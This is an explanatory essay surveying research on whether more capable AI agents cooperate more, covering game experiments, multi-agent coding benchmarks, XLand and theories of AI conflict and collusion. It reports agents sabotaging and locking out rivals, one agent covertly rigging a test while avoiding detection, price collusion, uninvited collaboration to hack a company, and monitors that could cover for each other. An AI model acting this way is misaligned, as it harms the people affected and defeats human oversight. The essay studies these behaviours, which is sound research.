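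The more capable models mostly did better here. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned over 85 percent of the cooperative payoff, while GPT-4o earned 24 percent. GPT-4o sometimes acted randomly to "stay unpredictable," even after identifying the better choice. But GPT-5.2, one of the stronger models, often missed the better outcome in Stag Hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does.

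Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four approaches can sustain cooperation among rational players. For reputation, the proof uses the fuller record. In practice, reputation worked badly. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that long histories may be hard for the agents to interpret, while a contract makes the changes explicit. He also warns that the comparison covers particular versions of each approach, and that other versions might rank differently. In a follow-up experiment, agents cooperated more when given a high score for similarity to their partner. Whether the score was meaningful or arbitrary made little difference, so this kind of cooperation could be easy to trigger by mistake.

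### Cooperative profiles of 41 models

Comparing six or eight models gives little evidence about capability in general. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model played six games from behavioural economics, usually as ten copies split into two groups of five.

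Larger models came closer to the best outcome for the group. On a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the outcome of selfish play, models scored about 0.06 lower for each tenfold increase in size. Reasoning versions weren't reliably better or worse, and neither were models with higher scores on a mathematics test.

The game mattered much more than the model's size. In the easiest game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group minus its own. If the others all choose 10, a player that chooses less lowers its own payoff, so the main obstacle is doubt that the others will choose 10. Play was close to the optimum in 64 percent of cases.

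In another game, ten players can each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100. Whatever remains is tripled and shared equally, so each unit taken gives the taker 1 point but reduces every player's share by 0.3. Each player gets 30 points if nobody takes anything and 10 if everyone takes the maximum. Play was close to the optimum in 0.5 percent of cases. Any gains in cooperativeness among larger models rarely held when players could benefit directly from taking more.

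Kumar and colleagues then had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. A model's behaviour in the games predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of its reports, even after accounting for the model's size and its results on three tests of general ability. They conclude that cooperative disposition is a measurable property separate from general ability.

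The pattern is inconsistent, though. In a game where agents draw on a shared pool to improve their own work, models that took more wrote worse reports on all three measures. But models that made more effort in the lowest-effort game wrote reports that were more accurate but lower in quality and less complete. Greedier play in the extraction game was associated with higher quality when players couldn't punish each other and lower quality when they could.

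Opposite estimates for two such similar games suggest that the statistical model had trouble separating their effects. The published formula also has no term for other differences between the 41 language models that produced all 3,473 observations, so the reported uncertainty is probably too small. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as predictive, not causal. Their evidence that disposition is separate from ability is suggestive, but the automation test isolates the difference more directly.

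In another set of tests, where agents had to give something up to cooperate, success did not rise steadily with model size. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), teams of OLMo 3.1 32B succeeded 27.3 percent of the time, while teams of the similarly sized Qwen3.6 27B succeeded 0.9 percent of the time. Different training can evidently matter more than a large difference in size. Similarly, whether larger networks made reinforcement-learning agents more cooperative depended on the game, Gathering or Wolfpack.

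### Governing a fishery

By contrast, groups of larger commercial models survived more often in GovSim, an older simulation from 2024 in which language-model agents live off a shared resource such as a fishery and must avoid exhausting it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result.

Capability should help with the kind of cooperation that GovSim rewards. An agent that overfishes soon runs out of fish itself, and working out how much the group can safely take requires arithmetic and foresight. Talking also helps agents agree on a limit. A model can therefore do well by understanding its own long-term interest, without being more willing to make sacrifices.

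Faulkner and colleagues added leaders to the fishery. Candidates ranging from competitive to altruistic proposed policies, and the other agents voted. Each agent still decided its own catch in private. With elected leaders, a measure of the group's welfare rose by 55.4 percent and the group survived 128.6 percent longer. Agents most often elected leaders who aimed to maximise the group's reward.

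In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents could write binding laws as short computer programs. Five agents shared a lake that held up to 100 units of fish. After each harvest, the remaining stock doubled, up to this limit. The group could take 50 units a round indefinitely and needed 35 in total to avoid starvation. Across eight models, all five agents avoided starvation for 12 rounds in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent of runs with them. The improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

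In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, too little for all five. Laws then made almost no difference, raising the share of runs that avoided starvation from zero to 2.5 percent. Letting the models reason at length raised that share to 27.5 percent, as did giving the community a reserve of 100 units.

The two improvements look the same only because Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has voted members out. All 11 successes with extra reasoning involved removing members, whereas 10 of the 11 successes with a reserve kept all five members. Extra reasoning helped the agents that remained, but removing the others was hardly cooperative.

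The agents' willingness to make sacrifices also depended on the prompt's wording. In a separate test with a fixed law, one sentence could raise the share of agents approving their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent.

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in much smaller models. Their agents spent energy whenever they generated text and shut down when it ran out. When told to maximise the group's total energy, agents donated energy to revive others, sometimes shutting down themselves as a result. They behaved quite differently when told to maximise their own energy. The models were the same in both conditions, so at least part of a language model's apparent disposition comes from its prompt.

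### Pairs of programmers

Software engineering is a more practical test of competence, since the agents have no opposing interests and failures are easy to detect. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could send each other messages at any time. A pair succeeded if its combined changes passed the tests for both features.

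Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that did both jobs. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which helped them avoid editing the same lines but had no significant effect on success. In one failed task, two agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

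Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 percent, one agent had explained its plan, but the other worked as if that plan would not be carried out. In 32 percent, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26 percent, communication broke down, for example when a question went unanswered. Some successful pairs divided the work, reserved particular lines or negotiated between plans without being told to, but this was rare.

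Part of the problem may be how the agents were organised. *Relic* (2026) reports a later comparison on 47 tasks of the same kind, all with Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent succeeded on 26 tasks, and an ordinary pair on only 13. A pair working within Relic, a system for organising agents, succeeded on 28, with neither agent in charge. The better arrangement more than doubled the pair's success with the same model, but the pair still barely outperformed a single agent.

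### Strangers and mixed teams

The programmers in these tests worked with copies of themselves. Agents trained by self-play had serious trouble with unfamiliar partners because their private conventions failed with anyone else. Language-model agents that write and run code now work well with such partners in some games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports the best results to date with unfamiliar partners in a newer version of *Overcooked* and in Yokai, a cooperative card game. The agents modelled their partners, signalled which conventions they intended to use and changed those conventions when a partner did something else.

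Hanabi is another cooperative card game, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The coding agents played it worse than specialised methods when paired with copies of themselves or with most unfamiliar partners, but better when paired with one hand-written program.

Adding a strong model to a team doesn't necessarily improve its teamwork. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams of three with teams in which each model played only with copies of itself. The mixed teams usually did better on basic tasks, but all six scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average.

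Agents may also coordinate without being asked. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.4 both coordinated in all 50 test worlds. Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in 40 of 40, and GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in the test, in 45 of 49. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in only 26 of 49, and a Google model from the company's more expensive range never did. In the main study, the difference lay mostly in whether agents wrote anything to the shared memory. Agents that never wrote may well have been able to coordinate, but they left their partners nothing to read.

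### Larger groups of newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the most varied tests of recent models. The company ran several experiments with groups of its own Claude agents, and the results ranged from impressive to alarming.

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. Teamwork may not explain the whole difference, because the group used about four times as much text and could search anywhere. In the parts of the software that both covered, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate for the amount of text used. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group found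 many that the separate agents missed.

Agents in that search could mostly ignore each other's mistakes. In a harder test, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Agents using the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that were never combined. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted, but their games were poor, as were all the others.

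Newer models cooperated better, but the most capable model was not the best collaborator. Mythos Preview found far more security flaws than Opus 4.8, yet agents running either model avoided conflict by working separately.

Anthropic also tested whether agents could pool information. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each agent also held private facts that favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. Capability seems to help a great deal with this task, but even the Mythos 5 groups did worse than a single agent given all the facts, which was almost always right.

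Similarity between agents also creates problems. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and couldn't communicate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Agents competing as sellers colluded, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round.

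The clearest test of disposition gave three agents incompatible instructions. Each had to convert the same software into a different programming language, so an agent could cooperate only by leaving its task unfinished. None initially knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

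How the conflicts ended depended strongly on the model. Of 120 conflicts between Mythos 5 agents, 98 percent ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to decide. Most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or were never resolved. But Anthropic doubts that capability explains the improvement, because Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace. The newer models may also have been trained differently in how to behave, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of greater capability.

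In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language performed best. The agent working in Rust privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught doing so. It won, and the other two gave up their assignments gracefully.

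## The argument that general capability brings cooperation

Anthropic's newer agents made peace far more often than its older ones, and the XLand agents gave way to each other more as they trained. If AI systems generally become more cooperative as they become more capable, developers can work on capability and expect cooperation to follow.

### Four premises

The strongest version of the argument starts from XLand:

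1. Agents trained for broad competence cooperated in tests they had not trained on.
2. What they did was cooperation, not avoidance of an obstacle.
3. Their growing capability caused it, not the mix of games, the design of the network or the likeness of their partners.
4. The effect will hold for stronger agents, for strangers and for agents with opposed interests.

Another reason to find the argument plausible is that two agents rarely have completely opposed interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) considers the 144 games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four possible outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have some interest in common. An agent that is good at getting what it wants in many situations might therefore learn to look for outcomes that suit both sides.

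Stooke and colleagues claim much less. They report that cooperation increased in their own tests, and offer a tentative explanation.

Early forum discussions of XLand were mostly about capability. One commenter compared the agents to GPT-1, the first and weakest model in OpenAI's GPT series, and expected larger versions to keep improving with more training. A sceptic pointed out that the test tasks had the same physics as the training tasks, so they were less new than they looked. Few people discussed cooperation, though one commenter was uneasy about how many of the games were competitive.

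### How new the tests were

The first premise has the best support. When either of two spheres would earn them reward, later checkpoints more often left the one that the other player wanted. They also cooperated more with copies of themselves in Chicken, although they had never trained with any of these partners.

One objection is that the agents had practised similar skills in other games. Stooke and colleagues suggest this for hide and seek, where the agents also improved without training on the game. In training, an agent might have had to keep another player in view while that player pursued its own goal. This hardly weakens the argument, which depends on skills carrying over from one game to another.

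A more serious problem is that the agent failed at a simpler cooperative game. Its goal was to get its co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player's goal was to be near the agent, so it followed the agent around. Both would have earned reward if the agent had simply walked to the floor and waited, but it never did.

Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want or believe. Because the agent couldn't see the co-player's goal, it would have had to try different movements and watch how the co-player responded. It had not learned to do this in hundreds of thousands of varied games, but after about 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task, it consistently led its co-player to the floor.

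### Giving way to a player or to an obstacle

If a conveyor belt kept carrying away one of the two spheres, an agent would soon learn to take the other, and nobody would call that cooperation. GOAT favours the option with the highest estimated value, so it could lead an agent to treat a co-player like the conveyor belt.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes a similar distinction for social norms. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same water source, drinking there isn't a norm, because the landscape explains it. Agents that independently learn the best response to their surroundings may also behave alike without holding each other to any rule. To find out whether a pattern is a norm, Anagnou and Salge would remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other and see whether the pattern disappears.

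A comparable test for XLand would replace the co-player with a machine that took the contested sphere just as often. If the agent still left that sphere alone, its behaviour towards the co-player would need no social explanation.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the agents did distinguish between partners. In Chicken, they dominated early checkpoints but cooperated more with copies of themselves. However, they may have done so only because a well-trained player is harder to dominate than a clumsy one.

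Proponents of this argument can also reply that it doesn't matter why the agents cooperate, since two drivers who keep out of each other's way both get home whatever their reasons. That is fair for the tests, but the reason matters for predicting what the agents will do elsewhere. An agent that gives way only to avoid a damaging contest will stop giving way when its rival is weak.

Another of the agents' habits fits this less flattering explanation. They tag any player that holds an object relevant to their own goal, whatever that player intends to do with it, which removes anyone who might be in the way. Stooke and colleagues list this tagging among the agents' generally useful behaviours.

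The sphere test also does not show whether anyone benefited. Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation as finding ways to improve the players' joint welfare. Stooke and colleagues found that avoiding conflict did not necessarily raise the agent's own score. When it didn't, any joint gain would have to come from the co-player's score.

### Capable partners or weak rivals

Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation requires both sides to be capable of it. An early checkpoint may be too clumsy to cooperate with, which would explain why later checkpoints dominated it. When an agent meets an equally strong player, cooperation becomes possible and the agent prefers it.

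The payoffs in Chicken suggest another explanation. Suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and nothing if both try to dominate. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Against a partner that gives way with probability p, the expected scores are:

- cooperate: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- dominate: 4p

Domination earns more on average than cooperation whenever p is greater than one half. If an early checkpoint does not fight back 90 percent of the time, dominating it earns an average of 3.6 points and cooperating earns 2.8. A strong agent would then dominate a weak one even if the weak one were able to cooperate.

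The two explanations predict different results when the agent plays with a skilled partner that always gives way. If cooperation only needs two capable players, the agent should cooperate with this partner, but if the agent dominates whoever lets it, the partner should fare as badly as a beginner. Stooke and colleagues didn't run this test, though Weis and colleagues' learning agents mostly defected against players that didn't reward cooperation.

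The agents may also have cooperated more over time because they were paired with exact copies of themselves, which shared all their habits. The researchers could have separated the effect of this similarity from that of capability by pairing the final agent with an equally strong agent from an independent training run.

Similarity could matter even more for agents that can reason about each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe an agent in a prisoner's dilemma that thinks its opponent is similar enough to make the same choice. It might cooperate because it expects that if it does, its opponent will too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. This reasoning gives an agent no reason to cooperate with an opponent that thinks differently. Similarity also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since Anthropic's agents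 defected together.

### Capability or experience

An increase in cooperative games probably didn't cause the change in XLand, because the games became more competitive on average. But the co-players in training also became much stronger. An agent that often meets strong rivals and sometimes meets weak ones may learn that fighting the strong ones wastes time but that it can push the weak ones aside. This would produce both results in Chicken.

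Learning such lessons is part of becoming capable, so one could still argue that capability was the cause, but the result then depends on whom the agents met in training. An equally skilled agent that had trained only with weak rivals might have learned to dominate everyone. The agents' final scores relative to the reference players were also higher in more competitive games, so training seems to have improved them most where there was the least room for cooperation.

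A similar dispute arose in 2026, after OpenAI agents with separate tasks worked together, without being asked to, to hack the company Hugging Face. Some gave up their own runs to help the group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident. Some observers think earlier training in teams explains the sacrifices. Suppose five agents each receive the team's total reward. If one gives up a 20 percent chance of earning a point to raise each teammate's chance by 10 percentage points, the team gains an expected 0.4 points and loses 0.2. Training would therefore strengthen this behaviour, which might then persist when the agents no longer share rewards.

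OpenAI has said that it trains agents to work together, and it believes this led to some uninvited collaboration during training. Others think the agents may have been following instructions they found in their environment, or that capable agents can learn to help each other without sharing rewards. Only the last explanation would give much support to the argument that capability brings cooperation. A good test of that explanation would be to train the same model with purely individual rewards.

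### Capability as an amplifier

Another view is that capability makes agents better at whatever their incentives reward, whether or not that is cooperation. In experiments with two games, larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack, which fits this view well.

Hammond and colleagues expect something similar from advanced AI. They distinguish three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

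- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some without being worse for any.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people don't want them to.

They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing aims that go against what people want. In one of their examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which leaves fewer tables for everyone else than a less capable assistant would.

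The amplifier view explains more of the evidence than the claim that capability brings cooperation, but not all of it. In Yadav and colleagues' simulation, o3 withheld information even though neither its incentives nor its instructions gave it a reason to. Models seem to acquire dispositions in training that can't be deduced from their capability or a game's payoffs.

### Who decides what is at stake

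In most of these games, the researchers also set the agents' payoffs. Anagnou and Salge argue that the results therefore follow largely from those payoffs, much as older mathematical models of cooperation predict. If researchers tell a language model to maximise its points in a game where cooperation earns more points, its cooperation shows that it can play the game, but not what goals it would have if nobody had mentioned points.

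Many experiments with people have the same limitation, but researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory. They know very little about what language models care about outside it. Anagnou and Salge give the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. The agent is told to get a good deal, but it may also try to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a numerical value, so a payoff table cannot predict what will happen when many such agents trade with each other.

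The objection also applies to reinforcement learning, where the designers write the reward. XLand's reward gave agents an incentive to save time but did not in itself give them an incentive to benefit a co-player. The agents kept these priorities in games they had never seen, so testing them on new games did not remove the designers' influence.

Still, payoffs alone don't determine whether agents cooperate. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of a language model decided how much to give each other over twelve rounds. The higher-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. The rules were the same for all three, so the different results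 must have come from differences between the models. Those differences may be due to how their developers trained them rather than how capable they were.

Agents don't necessarily cooperate more when the points are left out, either. In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, agents were told that they would die if they ran out of energy, but were not instructed to survive. When resources were extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents, in some cases at rates of more than 80 percent. Anagnou and Salge consider this weaker evidence than some of their other examples because they suspect that the models were reproducing human attitudes to death from their training text.

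They propose presenting the same situation in two ways, once with explicit payoffs and once with an open question, such as what the model would recommend. A difference between the answers would show what the model itself contributes to the choice. To learn how capability affects cooperation, researchers would have to repeat this with weaker and stronger models whose developers had trained them to behave in the same way. Otherwise, a model might be more cooperative only because it was trained to be.

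### Why capable agents might still fight

The last premise extends the XLand result to stronger agents with opposed interests. Jesse Clifton, of the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, set out a research programme in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. Clifton's later essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines why artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems with very broad abilities, would fight when all of them would prefer some other outcome.

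One cause is private information. Suppose two agents want the same 100 hours of computing time, and a fight would cost each of them the equivalent of 20 hours. The first agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival is weak and will surrender everything. A strong rival would fight, and each side would then have an even chance of winning all 100 hours. Demanding everything is worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (50 − 20) = 79 hours

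on average, compared with 50 for an equal split. The demand is rational although it leads to a fight three times in ten. When a fight does happen, each side can expect only 30 hours from it, so both would have done better to split the time. More intelligence wouldn't change this calculation, but proof of the rival's strength would.

Agents may also be unable to make binding promises. If one agent expects another to become much more powerful, it may attack now because the other can't credibly promise to hold back later. But binding commitments can prevent agreement too. If both agents commit in advance to accepting no less than 60 of the 100 hours, no division can satisfy both.

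Finally, some agents may have preferences that favor conflict, such as valuing harm to a rival or preferring endless punishment to a compromise. Clifton warns that training could produce such preferences if it selects agents for doing better than their opponents, because an agent can then improve its rank by hurting others, even if doing so also harms itself. XLand largely avoided this pressure because it compared agents on their own scores in a shared set of tasks.

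There is a good case for optimism, because AI systems may be able to do things that people and states cannot, such as proving their intentions by letting a rival inspect a copy of them. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. Language models already cooperate much more when they can sign contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator.

Clifton answers that these abilities may come too late. AI systems might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect each other, and a system that spends time making itself transparent could fall behind a rival that doesn't. The most complex systems may also be too hard to verify. Partial progress could make things worse, because an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*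 adds that promises and openness alone can't solve miscoordination or a preference for conflict.

These theoretical arguments show that intelligent agents can fail to find a peaceful solution even when one exists, but they include no estimate of how often capable agents would fight.

### Strangers with different habits

AI agents that are unfamiliar with each other can fail to cooperate even when their interests agree. Hammond and colleagues showed this with two versions of GPT-3.5 in simulated driving. They trained one on the American convention of moving right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models.

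A more capable pair might notice that their conventions clashed and agree on a side, provided that they had time to talk.

Jha and colleagues' *Overcooked* results support a modest form of the premise, that broadly trained agents get better at working with strangers who share their goals. The results do not show whether this is also true with strangers who have different goals.

### The case for training cooperation directly

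Dafoe and colleagues argue that researchers should study cooperative skills directly instead of waiting for them to appear. Many famous successes in AI came from two-player games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent has no chance to cooperate in such a game, however strong it becomes. Dafoe and colleagues also found that work on pure conflict made up around 10 to 15 percent of the relevant citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, but only 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other research on groups of agents.

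They divide the skills needed for cooperation into four kinds: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. In heavy traffic, for example, a driver may be willing to make room for someone who needs to cross several lanes, but only if that person won't stay in the driver's own lane. Even if the driver understands what the other person wants, the other person still needs a way to make a believable promise.

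XLand partly supports their case. Its agents played cooperative games as well as competitive ones, so their behaviour doesn't show that cooperation appears without an opportunity to practise it. The agent that failed to lead its willing co-player learned to do so quickly once it trained on that task. One early forum proposal went further and suggested adding XLand agents whose only objective was to help another player.

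The strongest reason to doubt that cooperation needs special training is that general skills provide much of what it requires. A language model that can explain its plans and understand an answer already has two of the four skills to some degree. But o3's refusal to share shows that having such skills doesn't guarantee using them. Direct training can also make agents easy to exploit, as happened with the prosocial agents in Melting Pot, which had practised only with cooperators.

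Dafoe and colleagues accept that their programme could do harm. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Competition between groups may also be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within them, which would make it hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to compete.

### When AI systems cooperate against people

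Even if all four premises were true, people might not want the resulting cooperation. Collusion usually means secret cooperation that harms others, such as companies agreeing to keep prices high, but Hammond and colleagues use the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. These systems may collude without intending to, and without exchanging anything a person would recognise as a message.

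Pricing programs already provide examples of cooperation between sellers that harms their customers. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning programs set prices. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars.

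Collusion could also undermine AI safety methods that rely on one system checking another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of dangerous actions will get past both. If they cover for each other or for the system they monitor, they could let every dangerous action through, so a willingness to help other AI systems would be a serious fault in a monitor.

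A group may also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025) illustrates this with games in which each task requires certain skills and each agent has only some of them. A team can complete a task if its members together have all the required skills. Testing each agent separately would therefore underestimate what the team can do, including any harm it can cause.

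Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill are usually good for society. They argue that cooperation benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They add that, historically, larger cooperative groups have often been more successful than smaller groups that lived at others' expense.

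Their hypothesis depends on the skill being widely shared. If AI systems become much better at cooperating with each other but not with people, the benefits could go only to the systems and whoever controls them. People outside that group would have no matching improvement to help them resist.
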